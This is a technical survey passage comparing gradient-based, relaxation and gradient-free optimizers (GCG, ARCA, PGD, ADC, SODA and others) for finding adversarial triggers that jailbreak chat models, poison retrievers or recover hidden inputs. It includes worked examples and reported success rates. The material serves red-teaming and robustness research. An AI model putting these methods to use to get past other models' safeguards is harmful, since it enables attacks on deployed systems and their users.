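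For these models, Ben-Tov and Sharif's matrix is close to the real situation, since it assumes that a remote language model returns only text. Withholding log-probabilities doesn't always hide them, though. Some interfaces have let users add a number to the logits of chosen tokens before the model selects one. A user can work out how far a token's logit was below the highest one by finding how much must be added before the model writes that token. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* calculates that any such method needs at least 1.53 to 3.57 queries per logit, depending on the precision, and its best method needed only about one more. A searcher would have to repeat these queries for every candidate trigger, because each one changes the logits.

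## Replacing tokens with the help of gradients

Someone with access to the model's parameters can compute gradients and does not need to reconstruct logits from queries. The best-known optimizers use these gradients to decide which tokens to replace. They differ mainly in which replacements they shortlist and how many of those they test by running the model.

### The first-order estimate

Suppose token a stands at one position of the trigger and the optimizer is considering token b instead. Their embeddings are e_a and e_b, and g is the gradient of the loss at e_a. Each number in g is the slope for one number in the embedding. Multiplying each slope by the distance its number would move, and adding up the products, gives an estimate of the change in loss:

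L(e_b) − L(e_a) ≈ (e_b − e_a) · g

The dot stands for this multiplying and adding. The estimate is first-order, meaning it uses only the slopes at e_a and ignores how they change between e_a and e_b.

*TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gradient on a one-hot vector gives the same number. Let h_v be the entry for token v in the one-hot vector at this position. The embedding is Σ_v h_v e_v, so the slope of the loss with respect to h_v is e_v · g. Replacing token a with token b changes h_a from 1 to 0 and h_b from 0 to 1. The estimated change in the loss is therefore e_b · g − e_a · g, which is the formula above multiplied out.

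An optimizer that compares replacements at one position can ignore e_a · g, because it is the same for all of them. The term differs between positions, so an optimizer that compares replacements across positions has to include it. Suppose the current tokens have one-hot slopes of −3 at position 1 and 1 at position 2, and the best replacements have slopes of −4 and −2, respectively. The replacement at position 1 has the lower slope, but its estimated drop in loss is only 1, compared with 3 at position 2.

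A toy example shows how the estimate can fail. Each embedding has two coordinates, x and y, and the loss is (x − 1)² + y². The current token is at (0, 0), where the loss is 1 and the gradient is (−2, 0). The vocabulary contains three possible replacements.

| Token | Embedding | Predicted change | Predicted loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | (3, 0) | −6 | −5 | 4 |
| c | (1, 0.5) | −2 | −1 | 0.25 |
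| d | (0.5, 0.5) | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |

An optimizer that relies on the estimate picks b and raises the loss from 1 to 4. The slope at (0, 0) does point towards b, but the loss reaches its minimum a third of the way there and then rises. The predicted loss of −5 is impossible because a sum of squares can't be negative. If the optimizer instead takes the two tokens with the lowest predicted losses, b and c, and computes the true loss of each, it picks c, the best of the three.

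In this example, the true change equals the predicted change plus the squared distance between the two embeddings, so the error is 9 for b, 1.25 for c and 0.5 for d. A language model's loss doesn't follow such a simple rule.

In *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024), Su, Nakov and Cardie measured how reliable the estimate is for retrievers, which are embedding models that find the passages closest to a search query. The token ranked first by the gradient was the best replacement 9% of the time, and the best replacement was in the top ten 58% of the time. Ten tokens drawn at random from their example vocabulary of 32,500 would include the best one about 0.03% of the time. The estimate is therefore very good at narrowing down the vocabulary but poor at picking the best token.

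### From HotFlip to GCG

HotFlip still used the estimate to make the final choice. To raise a classifier's loss, Ebrahimi and colleagues looked for the character change anywhere in the text with the largest predicted increase in loss. They combined several changes with a beam search that kept the most promising altered texts at each step. They computed a new gradient for each text in the beam and scored each sequence of changes by adding up the predicted increases.

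Estimating losses from gradients saves a lot of computation. For five changes to a 500-character text, with 70 possible characters and a beam of ten texts, computing the exact loss of every option would take roughly 1.75 million runs of the classifier (10 × 5 × 500 × 70). HotFlip needs about 50 forward passes and 50 backward passes. A greedy search that kept only one text fooled the classifier less often than the beam search, especially when the classifier had to be confident in its wrong answer.

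Wallace and colleagues made two changes to find universal triggers. They averaged the gradient over a batch of inputs, so that the estimate favoured tokens that would help on many inputs. They also used the estimate only to shortlist tokens, then chose among them by computing the actual loss. Their search goes through the trigger from left to right. At each position, it might try the 20 tokens with the best estimates in each of the beam's five triggers. It then computes the loss of the resulting 100 candidates on the current batch and keeps the best five for the next position.

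Testing more tokens per position greatly improved the results on sentiment classification, even with a beam size of one. A wider beam added little on classification but helped substantially on reading comprehension, possibly because the trigger words there depend more on each other, so the search has to keep some combinations that don't look best at first.

AutoPrompt updates a single trigger instead of keeping a beam of candidates. At each step, Shin and colleagues select one position, shortlist between 10 and 100 tokens for it, and run the model with each of them. They compute the gradient on one batch of examples and score the shortlisted tokens on another, so they are less likely to choose a token because of a quirk in a single batch. After every step they score the trigger on held-out development data, and they return the best trigger from the whole run, so a bad late step does no harm.

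Zou and colleagues kept most of AutoPrompt but stopped choosing in advance which token position to change. One step of GCG with their standard settings goes as follows.

1. Compute the gradient on the one-hot vectors at all 20 positions of the trigger.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative slopes.
3. Build 512 candidates. For each one, choose a position at random and put a random token from its shortlist there.
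4. Run the model on all the candidates and continue from the one with the lowest loss.

The shortlists contain 20 × 256 = 5,120 replacements, and each step tests about a tenth of them. A full run evaluates 256,000 candidates but, with a single template, needs only 500 backward passes, one per step, so computing the gradient is a very small part of the total computation. Only a comparison with gradient-free searches can show whether the gradient helps enough to justify needing the model's parameters.

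GCG shortlists the same number of tokens at every position, so it never compares slopes between positions and can leave out the e_a · g term. The random draw lets it test lower-ranked tokens too, which is useful because the best replacement is often not near the top of the ranking.

Searching over all positions gave GCG a much lower loss than AutoPrompt in Zou and colleagues' comparison. The task was to make a model write a specified string, and both methods ran for 500 steps with a batch of 512 candidates. The average final loss was 0.1 for GCG and 0.5 for AutoPrompt on Vicuna 7B, and 0.3 and 0.9 on Llama 2 7B.

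The comparison may be somewhat unfair to AutoPrompt. Zou and colleagues gave it the same settings as GCG, including a shortlist of 256 tokens. AutoPrompt considers changes at only one position per step, so it has at most 256 different candidates, and a batch of 512 must contain many duplicates. If the draws were random, as in GCG, AutoPrompt would have tested about 221 different candidates per step and GCG about 487. Some of GCG's advantage could come from testing more candidates rather than from any special benefit of choosing between positions.

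Su and colleagues argue that spreading the candidates across positions should help because good replacements are concentrated near the top of each position's ranking. With a trigger of 30 tokens and a limit of 150 evaluations, the five top-ranked tokens at every position should therefore make a stronger set than the 150 top-ranked tokens at one position. Their optimizer, AGGD, starts by testing the top five at every position. If none of these 150 candidates lowers the loss, it tests the tokens ranked sixth to tenth at each position, and continues down the rankings until a candidate does.

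A search that picks one position at random has no fallback when no shortlisted token helps at any position, so it keeps testing the same failures. On one retriever, the share of queries with an adversarial passage in the top 20 results was 15 to 17 percentage points higher for AGGD than for a one-position search that Su and colleagues call HotFlip. This result supports drawing candidates from all positions, but it doesn't show whether AGGD is better than GCG, which also does this, because GCG was not among the baselines. Ben-Tov and Sharif note that work on retrievers has been slow to adopt optimizers developed for chat models, although the search problem is the same.

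### Many templates and several models

When a search uses many templates, GCG computes a gradient for each one, rescales it to length 1, and adds the results to produce one shortlist per position. It then tests every candidate on all the templates and keeps the one with the lowest summed loss.

The rescaling keeps one template from determining the shortlist by itself. For example, two templates might give the following one-hot slopes for tokens u and v at some position.

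| | Slope for u | Slope for v |
|---|---|---|
| Template 1 | −8 | −6 |
| Template 2 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Plain sum | −7.2 | −6.6 |
| Sum after rescaling | 0 | −1.2 |

The plain sum ranks u above v, although u should help on template 1 and hurt on template 2. Template 1's gradient has length 10 and template 2's has length 1, so rescaling divides the first row by 10 and leaves the second unchanged. The sum then ranks v above u, and v should help on both templates. However, the shortlist is no longer based on quite the same quantity as the final choice, which still uses the ordinary losses, so u can still be chosen if both tokens make the shortlist and enter the batch.

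Zou and colleagues add the templates gradually, using the same rule as SlotGCG, and report better results than from optimizing on every template at once.

A single search can target several models at once if they use the same tokenizer. Entry 500 of each model's one-hot gradient then refers to the same token, so the optimizer can add the gradients entry by entry. Gradients on the embeddings generally can't be added this way, because two models can have embeddings of different lengths, and even at equal lengths the numbers may mean different things. If the tokenizers differ, the entries of the one-hot gradients don't refer to the same tokens either, so a joint search has to combine the models at some other stage, for example by scoring the same text on each.

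Wallace and colleagues had earlier averaged gradients over two models, and one of their experiments shows how much the second model helps. They searched for a short text that would make a reading comprehension model answer "new york" to any question beginning with "where". One search used a single BiDAF model, and the other used two BiDAF models trained with different random seeds. The table gives the share of questions that each model answered with "new york".

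| Model under test | Search on one model | Search on two models |
|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 46.7% | 42.9% |
| QANet | 9.4% | 14.4% |
| BiDAF with ELMo embeddings | 5.9% | 30.7% |
| BiDAF with character inputs | 9.4% | 8.4% |

The trigger found using two models was slightly weaker on BiDAF and much stronger on one of the three models outside the search, while its effect on the other two changed little. Adding a near-copy of the same model can therefore help the trigger transfer, but not reliably. For "why" questions, adding the second model made no difference because both searches returned the same trigger.

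### When no single replacement helps

GCG and AutoPrompt change one token at a time, so they can get stuck even if they predict the effect of each change perfectly. For example, a trigger might have two positions, each of which can hold token A or token B.

| | Second token A | Second token B |
|---|---|---|
| First token A | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| First token B | 1.5 | 0.2 |

A search that starts at AA can move to AB or BA, and both raise the loss from 1.0 to 1.5. If it accepts only improvements, it stays at AA, although BB has a loss of 0.2. AA is a local minimum, a trigger that no allowed move improves. AGGD would also stop making progress here, because the lower-ranked candidates it tries still replace only one token at a time.

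Beam search is one way to avoid this problem. With a beam of two, the left-to-right search of Wallace and colleagues tries both tokens at the first position and keeps AA and BA. It then tries both tokens at the second position of each and finds BB. With a beam of one, it would have discarded BA.

GCG can also escape because, as Zou and colleagues write the algorithm, its last step replaces the current trigger with the best candidate even if that candidate's loss is higher. From AA, GCG therefore moves to AB or BA, each with a loss of 1.5. From AB, it can move back to AA, with a loss of 1.0, or on to BB, with a loss of 0.2, so it chooses BB.

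This can fail when the barrier is wider. Suppose a trigger has three positions, and the loss is 1.0 for AAA, 1.5 for any trigger with one B, 2.0 for any trigger with two Bs, and 0.2 for BBB. GCG steps from AAA to, say, AAB. The best move from there is back to AAA, so the search alternates between AAA and triggers with one B until the random draw leaves AAA out of the batch. Only then does it move to a trigger with two Bs, which is one step from BBB.

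The simplest remedy is to restart from another trigger, since a search that begins at BA reaches BB immediately. How often real searches need restarts seems to depend on the task. Unlike Cardoso and colleagues, Wallace and colleagues reached similar losses each time they tried several random restarts, which suggests that many triggers work about equally well on their tasks.

#### Changing several tokens at once

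An optimizer that may replace both tokens in one step can go straight from AA to BB, but the first-order estimate can't show that the pair is worth trying. The estimate for a change at several positions is the sum of the estimates for the separate changes, so it leaves out any effect that the tokens have only in combination. BB lowers the loss by 0.8, but the sum would predict an increase of 1.0 even if the figures for the single replacements were exact.

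The optimizer can just as easily make the opposite error. If AA had a loss of 1.0, AB and BA 0.5 each, and BB 1.5, each replacement would lower the loss on its own, but making both would raise it. This may happen, for example, when both new tokens supply the same word and the trigger needs it only once.

The faster attack that Ebrahimi and colleagues used in training was an early version of such an update. They computed one gradient per text and changed up to a fifth of the characters at once, choosing the most promising changes. In a text of 500 characters, that means up to 100 changes based on a gradient that was accurate only before the first change.

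Later optimizers choose the number of changes more carefully. I-GCG, a successor to GCG that Xu and colleagues describe, adapts the number of positions it changes as the search proceeds. Running the model on the combined trigger before accepting it also guards against bad combinations, but requires one more evaluation.

### Averaging gradients over random tokens

*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) introduces ARCA, an optimizer that averages the gradients at several randomly chosen tokens to better estimate the effect of distant tokens. ARCA substitutes each random token into the position being optimized, and can compute all the gradients in parallel in a single batch. It then ranks the vocabulary by the dot product with the average gradient and tests the best-ranked tokens exactly.

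In the toy case with the loss (x − 1)² + y², suppose the random tokens are b, c and d. The gradients there are (4, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1), and their average is (1, 0.67). The scores are 3 for b, 1.33 for c and 0.83 for d, where lower is better. Token b, which ranked first using the gradient at the current token, now ranks last. A shortlist of two contains d and c, and the exact test picks c. Averaging improves the ranking here, but it doesn't help estimate the size of the change. The current token scores 0, so the averaged estimate predicts that every replacement would raise the loss, although c and d both lower it.

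Jones and colleagues tested ARCA by having it search for prompts that a language model would complete with the name of a given US senator. They compared ARCA with AutoPrompt on GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J, both with all tokens allowed and with only lowercase tokens.

| Model | Tokens allowed | AutoPrompt | ARCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | All | 58% | 72% |
| GPT-2 | Lowercase only | 30% | 55% |
| GPT-J | All | 50% | 58% |
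| GPT-J | Lowercase only | 26% | 41% |

ARCA did better in all four cases, and its lead was larger when the rules excluded more prompts. In another test on GPT-2, the outputs were three-token phrases taken from online comments. ARCA succeeded 58% of the time and AutoPrompt 29%, counting only phrases for which at least one run of any method had found a prompt. Jones and colleagues credit these gains to the averaging, because it is the only difference in how the two methods rank tokens when the output is fixed. Averaging requires the model to process more inputs per step, so AutoPrompt might close part of the gap if it used the same amount of computation on a longer shortlist.

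ARCA can also search for the output together with the prompt. For example, an auditor might want any French prompt that the model continues in English, whatever the English words are. Ordinary gradients are misleading for output tokens because they reflect how a token affects the tokens after it, but not how likely the model was to write the token itself. The gradient of the log-probability is therefore zero for the last output token. ARCA takes each token's own probability from the model's next-token probabilities, which one forward pass gives exactly for the whole vocabulary, and uses the averaged gradient only for the rest. In the search for French or German prompts with English continuations, ARCA found examples and AutoPrompt found none.

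*GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) combines gradient averaging with changes at several positions in each step, in an optimizer called GASLITE. The task was to add up to 100 passages to a collection so that a retriever would return at least one of them for a large and varied set of queries that the searcher had not seen. GASLITE did better than an earlier corpus-poisoning attack, which put a passage into the top ten results for fewer than 6% of queries. A simulated perfect attack did better still on many of the retrievers, so GASLITE's search missed much stronger passages. Because the comparison with the earlier attack was between complete methods, it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from averaging and how much from changing several positions per step.

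### Momentum

GCG discards its gradient after every step. MAC, which Ben-Tov and Sharif used for their tests of different losses, carries part of it over. A common form of this idea, known as momentum, is

m_t = μ m_(t−1) + (1 − μ) g_t

where g_t is the gradient at step t, m_t is the running average that the optimizer uses for its ranking, and μ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the past it keeps. With μ = 0, only the current gradient counts and the method is plain GCG.

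Suppose the one-hot slopes for token u over three steps are −0.9, 0.9 and −0.9, perhaps because each step uses a different batch of templates. The slope for token v is −0.5 at every step. At the third step, GCG ranks u first. With μ = 0.5 and a running average that starts at zero, the average is −0.34 for u and −0.44 for v, so MAC ranks v first because it has looked useful at every step.

The weakness of momentum is that it reuses gradients computed for earlier triggers. Replacing one token can change the gradients at all the other positions, so gradients from five steps ago may be of little use for the current trigger. Momentum should therefore help when the noise between batches is larger than the real change in the gradients between steps.

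When the search optimizes one prompt at a time, there is no noise from changing batches, and the measured benefit of momentum is tiny. *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum* (2024) compared several values of μ on Vicuna, with five runs for each. Values from 0.2 to 0.6 raised the success rate by an average of 1.3% over plain GCG and reduced the steps to success from 12.62 to 12.46. The paper calls this a significant improvement, but saving a sixth of a step is hardly worthwhile, and larger values of μ tended to make the search worse. In Xu and colleagues' tests on three open models, MAC's success rate was two points above GCG's on each model, so the small gain may well be real.

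### Direction before step size

GCG, MAC and I-GCG rank replacements by a dot product that depends on both how well the movement to the new token lines up with the downhill direction and how far away that token is. A distant token can therefore score well even if most of the movement towards it is sideways. Adding a fourth token, f, to the toy case shows this. The downhill direction at the current token is the negative gradient, (2, 0), and the cosine measures how closely the movement follows it.

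| Token | Embedding | Predicted change | Cosine with downhill direction | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | (3, 0) | −6 | 1.00 | 4 |
| f | (3, 4) | −6 | 0.60 | 20 |
| c | (1, 0.5) | −2 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| d | (0.5, 0.5) | −1 | 0.71 | 0.5 |

A shortlist of two by dot product contains b and f, and both make the loss worse. Xu and colleagues' optimizer, TAO, first shortlists by cosine, which gives b and c. It then draws its candidates from the shortlist at random, with a probability for each token that depends on the predicted change:

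P(v) = exp(S_v / γ) / Σ_u exp(S_u / γ)

S_v is the predicted fall in loss from switching to token v, and the temperature γ controls how strongly sampling favours tokens with larger predicted falls. Like GCG, TAO then computes the actual loss for each sampled candidate and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

The cosine removes f but gives b a perfect score, because b lies straight downhill and its only fault is being too far away. The second stage then favours b for its large step. At a temperature of γ = 1, each draw picks b 98% of the time and c only 2%. At γ = 4, c's share rises to 27%. So TAO corrects for tokens that lie off to the side but still overrates tokens that overshoot, and finding c depends on the exact test and a suitable temperature. TAO also replaces only one token per step, so the barrier between AA and BB remains.

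It is hard to tell from TAO's main results how much the new ranking helps, because the method also uses a different loss. Xu and colleagues report that, in tests of the separate components, the ranking raised the success rate and reduced the number of steps. In their main comparison, TAO and I-GCG both succeeded on every request with all three open models, whereas GCG succeeded on between 54% and 98%. Because TAO and I-GCG both reached 100%, these success rates can't show whether the new ranking is better than the plain dot product that I-GCG uses.

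## Optimizing continuous vectors and rounding them to tokens

GCG and similar methods keep the trigger as real tokens throughout the search, so every change is a jump from one embedding to another, often too large for the gradient to predict its effect. A continuous relaxation avoids these jumps by representing each position as a soft token, a continuous vector, and using gradient descent to move all the positions slightly at each step. The optimizer rounds the soft tokens to real ones either during the optimization or at the end.

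Some methods let the soft token be any vector with the same dimension as the token embeddings. Others restrict it to a mixture, a weighted average of token embeddings, Σ_v w_v e_v, whose weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. A mixture with all its weight on one token equals that token's embedding.

Like GCG, a relaxation needs gradients and a differentiable loss, but the searcher must also be able to feed embeddings into the model. Each step takes only one forward pass and one backward pass, plus another forward pass if the searcher tests the rounded trigger, whereas GCG scores hundreds of candidates per step.

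### The rounding gap

A toy case with the loss (x − 1)² + y² and three tokens shows what can go wrong.

| Soft or real token | Embedding | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| p | (0, 1) | 2 |
| q | (2, −1) | 2 |
| r | (1, 0.5) | 0.25 |
| Half p, half q | (1, 0) | 0 |

Gradient descent on the weights moves toward half p and half q, the only mixture with a loss of 0. The usual rounding rule then picks the token with the largest weight. Here p and q tie, and choosing either raises the loss to 2. The best token is r, but its weight in the mixture is zero, so the solution gives no sign that r is the best choice.

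Rounding to the nearest embedding would find r, which is 0.5 away from the mixture, while p and q are 1.41 away. But this works only because the toy loss is the squared distance from (1, 0), so the nearest token is always the best. With a language model's loss, the nearest token may not be the best.

*Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization* (Hu, Yu et al., 2024) found that the loss rises sharply after rounding because the optimized mixtures are usually spread over many tokens. The weight vector of an even mixture of k tokens is at a Euclidean distance of √(1 − 1/k) from the nearest one-hot vector. This distance is 0.71 for two tokens and almost 1 for a thousand, compared with 0.014 for a mixture that is 99% one token and 1% another. The main relaxations differ mostly in how they keep this distance small.

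### Sampling with Gumbel noise

Guo and colleagues introduced GBDA, the Gradient-based Distributional Attack, in 2021. It stores a score φ_v for every vocabulary entry at every position and turns the scores into mixture weights with

w_v = exp((φ_v + g_v)/τ) / Σ_u exp((φ_u + g_u)/τ)

where g_v is random noise from the Gumbel distribution and τ is a temperature. At each step, the optimizer draws new noise, runs the model on the resulting mixtures, and uses the gradient to adjust the scores. Without noise and at τ = 1, this is the ordinary softmax, and scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the top token 67% of the weight. At τ = 0.1, it gets more than 99.99%.

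At a low temperature, almost every draw is close to a single real token, and tokens with higher scores are drawn more often. This makes r the best solution in the toy case. Always drawing r gives a loss of 0.25, while drawing p and q half the time each gives an average loss of about 2, even though an equal mixture of the two would have a loss of 0.

However, a low temperature also weakens the gradient. Hu and colleagues point out that with softmax weights, the gradient for a token's score is proportional to the token's current weight. A token whose weight has fallen to 0.0001 therefore gets almost no gradient, even if switching to it would help.

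Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, note another weakness. Each draw may look like a real token, but the sampling does not make the scores settle on one. Many different triggers can therefore remain plausible when optimization ends. Ben-Tov and Sharif's version of GBDA draws 100 triggers and returns the one with the lowest loss.

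Soft-GCG, which Çakar, Guan and Kehe present in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, uses the same formula but lowers the temperature during the search. One schedule lowers it steadily from 2 to 0.1. Another lowers it from 2.5 to 1 in the first half of the search, to 0.5 in the next quarter and to 0.01 in the last quarter. The search can therefore blend tokens freely at first, but by the end each soft token is close to a single real token. The final trigger consists of the highest-scoring token at each position.

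### Rounding at every step

PEZ, from Wen and colleagues, keeps a continuous vector for each trigger position but never feeds it to the model. At each step, it finds the token embedding nearest to each vector, computes the gradient at those embeddings, and uses that gradient to update the continuous vectors.

Suppose the free vector starts at p in the toy case and the step size is 0.1. The gradient at p is (−2, 2), so the vector moves to (0.2, 0.8), then (0.4, 0.6), then (0.6, 0.4). The nearest token is still p after two steps but r after three, so the model then runs on r and the loss falls to 0.25. Because PEZ keeps the free vector between steps, small moves can add up until another token is nearest. If PEZ replaced the vector with its nearest token after each step, it would return to p every time.

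The gradient at r isn't zero, so the vector keeps moving and eventually reaches the region where q is nearest. PEZ therefore has to store the best trigger it has tested. It also computes each gradient at the rounded vector but applies it to the free vector, which is some distance away, so the direction may be wrong there.

The same idea works with mixtures. *Controlled Text Generation as Continuous Optimization with Multiple Constraints* (2021) uses a straight-through estimator, which runs the model on the token with the largest weight but uses the gradient to update the whole mixture.

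### Keeping the mixtures sparse

Projected gradient descent (PGD) updates the mixture weights directly and then projects them back to valid mixture weights. In the toy case, a search that starts at p has one-hot slopes of 2 for p, −6 for q and −1 for r. With a step size of 0.1, one step goes as follows.

| Stage | Weights for p, q, r | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Gradient step | 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 | Not a valid mixture |
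| Simplex projection | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.08 |
| Entropy projection | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.72 |

The simplex projection finds the closest valid mixture. It subtracts the same amount from every weight, here 0.2, and sets negative results to zero. This removes tokens with little weight, including r in this example. The entropy projection limits how spread out the mixture can be, measured by 1 − Σ w_v². Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.48, and a limit of 0.32 moves them to 0.8 and 0.2. This raises the loss but brings the mixture closer to a real token.

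PGD then rounds each mixture to the token with the largest weight, computes the loss of the rounded trigger, and keeps the trigger with the lowest loss so far. In their later REINFORCE experiments, Geisler and colleagues also decoded the rounded trigger to text and re-encoded it, so that they computed the loss on the tokens the model would receive if the trigger were entered as text.

In one example from the 2024 paper, the projections reduced about 65,000 possible tokens per position to about ten. The entropy projection may not contribute much to the final result, because adding it lowered the mean loss only from 0.085 to 0.078, with standard errors of about 0.01.

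*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) updates the weights by exponentiated gradient descent instead. It multiplies each weight by exp(−η × slope), where η is the step size, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The weights can't become negative, but a weight of exactly zero stays at zero. The method also penalises the divergence between each mixture and its rounded version.

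Hu and colleagues' optimizer, ADC, ties the permitted number of tokens to the progress of the search:

S = exp(number of target tokens the model still predicts wrongly)

Each position keeps only the S tokens with the largest weights, and S shrinks as the number of wrong predictions falls. Positions can therefore mix many tokens while the search is far from the target, but fewer as the predictions improve. S is about 22,000 with ten wrong predictions, 20 with three, and 1 with none, at which point each position holds a single real token. If S is 1.2 and the trigger has 20 positions, four randomly chosen positions keep two tokens and the other 16 keep one.

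ADC updates the weights directly instead of through a softmax, so a token with zero weight can return at the next step, as q did in the PGD example. But sparsity alone doesn't lead the search to r. Reducing an equal mix of p and q to one token leaves p or q, and at either one the gradient most strongly favours the other. ADC uses large steps, strong momentum and several random starts to improve its chances of not getting stuck this way.

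### Relaxations against token swapping

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) compared 14 optimizers under the same compute budget, and GBDA and PEZ trailed most of the token-swapping methods. Both used the learning rates from their original papers, and GBDA ran at a constant temperature. Using original settings may have favoured GCG, because its settings had been chosen for attacks on chat models. The comparison didn't include PGD, ADC or Soft-GCG.

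The papers proposing PGD and ADC each report better results for their own method. The table gives success rates on requests that chat models should refuse.

| Method and model | GCG | Relaxation | Limit on the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, Vicuna 1.3 7B | 83% | 87% | 60 seconds per request |
| ADC, Llama 2 7B | 53.8% | 96.2% | Similar computation |
| ADC, Vicuna 1.5 7B | 99.4% | 99.8% | Similar computation |
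| ADC, Zephyr 7B | 98.1% | 99.8% | Similar computation |

PGD's lead in the first row could easily be chance, since the benchmark had only 100 requests. Its time is an average over 25 requests processed in parallel, while GCG tested 256 candidates per step instead of the usual 512 because of memory limits. Geisler and colleagues tuned PGD on this model, using 50 of the requests, and counted a reply as a success if it lacked typical refusal phrases. In the earlier table of REINFORCE results, PGD with ordinary token forcing did better than GCG on Llama 3 but worse on Llama 2.

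Hu and colleagues matched computation more carefully and used a classifier to judge the full replies. By their count, ADC needed at most the equivalent of 240,000 forward passes and GCG 257,000. ADC's 42-point lead on Llama 2, over 520 requests, is too large to be chance. Some of it may come from restarts, because ADC divides its computation among 16 random starts and standard GCG uses one. On the other two models, GCG had almost no room to improve.

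The most dramatic claim, for Soft-GCG, has the weakest evidence. Soft-GCG took about 2.5 minutes on Llama 2 7B, against 81 for GCG, and reached a higher success rate. But Çakar and colleagues generated only one trigger per configuration in these long runs and checked the replies only for refusal phrases. In another of the paper's experiments, GCG scored 76% on this check and 0% when two classifiers judged the replies. On the smallest Gemma 3 model, Soft-GCG scored 100% even though the model's replies had become incoherent. The speed difference is plausible because each Soft-GCG step takes much less computation, but the success rates are weak evidence of which method finds better triggers.

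*Claudini* (2026) tests how well optimizers find a 15-token trigger that, as the only input, makes a model output ten random target tokens. The score is the token-forcing loss at a fixed compute budget, so it doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of a reply. An AI agent wrote and tuned new optimizers. Its best one, built on ADC, reached a mean loss of 0.26 on held-out targets with Qwen2.5 7B. The best existing optimizer after automated tuning, a GCG variant, reached 2.45.

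Most of the agent's other relaxations did badly. On the targets used for development, the best one reached a loss of 0.12, compared with 8.7 for a version of PGD, 11.9 for ADC with a straight-through estimator, and 12.1 for ADC with a different sparsity rule. The agent tried 46 further settings for the winning design and none for these three, so tuning might have narrowed the gap. A good relaxation can clearly beat token swapping on this task, but the details of the method seem to matter more than the choice between relaxation and token swapping.

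### Recovering a hidden input

An ordinary trigger search has no known best answer, so a poor result may mean that the optimizer failed or that no good trigger exists. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino et al., 2025) removed this ambiguity by hiding an input and testing whether the optimizer could recover it from the model's output. The optimizer had full access to the model and was given the length of the input. A recovery counted as successful only if every token was correct and in the right place.

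Their own optimizer, SODA, works on softmax mixtures with a low temperature.

1. Give every token equal weight at every position.
2. Run the model on the mixtures, compare its output with the known output, and update the scores by gradient descent.
3. Shrink all the scores towards zero, which makes the weights more equal.
4. Round the mixtures, test the result, and stop if its loss is almost zero.

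SODA repeats steps 2 to 4, clears the optimizer's memory of earlier gradients every 50 steps, and restarts from random scores every 1,500. The main comparison used 10,000 inputs of one to ten random tokens and a very small model, TinyStories-33M. The optimizers received either all the logits for the next token or 25 tokens of generated text.

| Optimizer | Exact recovery from logits | Exact recovery from text |
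|---|---|---|
| SODA | 79.5% | 3.6% |
| PEZ | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| GCG | 11.8% | 1.7% |
| ARCA | 10.1% | 1.6% |

SODA's lead depends on more than the softmax mixture. Without score shrinking, resets and a change to how the gradient averages start, SODA recovered 23.4% of inputs from logits, about the same as the 24.6% for plain gradient descent on free vectors. Removing only the shrinking reduced SODA's recovery rate to 20.0%. This fits Hu and colleagues' objection to softmax weights, since shrinking the scores keeps low-scoring tokens from losing nearly all their weight and, with it, their gradient.

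Skapars and colleagues tuned each method and gave GCG a worst-case running time similar to SODA's. But the GCG algorithm they describe has no restarts and accepts only replacements that lower the loss, whereas the original can also move from one trigger to another with a higher loss. The comparison may therefore understate GCG's performance, though probably not by enough to explain the 68-point gap.

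The advantage may also shrink for longer inputs. SODA recovered every three-token input but only 13.6% of ten-token inputs, and many trigger searches use 20 tokens. On Qwen2.5 3B, a larger model with three times the vocabulary, it recovered 14.0% of six-token inputs and none with ten tokens.

Exact recovery is also a stricter goal than finding a trigger. Different inputs can produce the same text, so an input with a perfect loss may not be the hidden one. In a test with inputs of up to three tokens, where SODA was given only one token of output text, 98.2% of the inputs it reported as matches were not the original input. These are failures for someone reconstructing a user's prompt, but a trigger search can accept any input that produces the target.

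## Searching with loss values but no gradients

GCG and the continuous relaxations need the model's parameters to compute a gradient. A searcher who can read only the loss of each trigger has to find good replacements by testing them. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) uses a very crude test of this kind as a baseline against text classifiers. The baseline appends ten random tokens to a text and checks whether the classifier now mislabels it. If not, it draws ten new tokens and tries again, until it succeeds or runs out of queries. Each draw ignores the results of earlier draws, so the baseline needs only the predicted label.

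A loss value lets the search build on partial success. Most gradient-free searches use the loss only to compare triggers, so any score that ranked the triggers in the same order would work equally well.

### Random search

Random search keeps one trigger and tries random changes to it. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's version, each change replaces a block of neighbouring tokens, four at first and fewer later. The search tests 128 changes per step and keeps the best one if it lowers the loss. After 50 steps without improvement, it replaces the whole trigger and starts again, so it also has to store the best trigger from before each restart.

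Replacing a block of tokens at once can get the search past a barrier that stops single-token replacements, such as the one between AA and BB in the earlier two-token example.

Replacing long blocks of tokens becomes wasteful once the trigger partly works. Suppose one random token in ten could replace the current one without raising the loss. If the tokens act independently, four random tokens would all meet that condition only once in 10,000 tries. It therefore makes sense to use long blocks early, when there is little progress to undo, and shorter ones later.

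The restart rule can abandon a trigger that the search could still improve, because fifty steps test only 6,400 random replacements. If one replacement in 2,000 lowered the loss, the search would find at least one such replacement about 96% of the time. If only one in 20,000 did, it would miss them all about 73% of the time.

### Genetic search and the buffer of best triggers

Genetic search keeps a population of triggers. In each round, it scores them, selects parents from those with the lowest losses, and joins part of one parent to part of another to make new triggers. It also changes a few tokens at random. It needs only a loss value for each new trigger.

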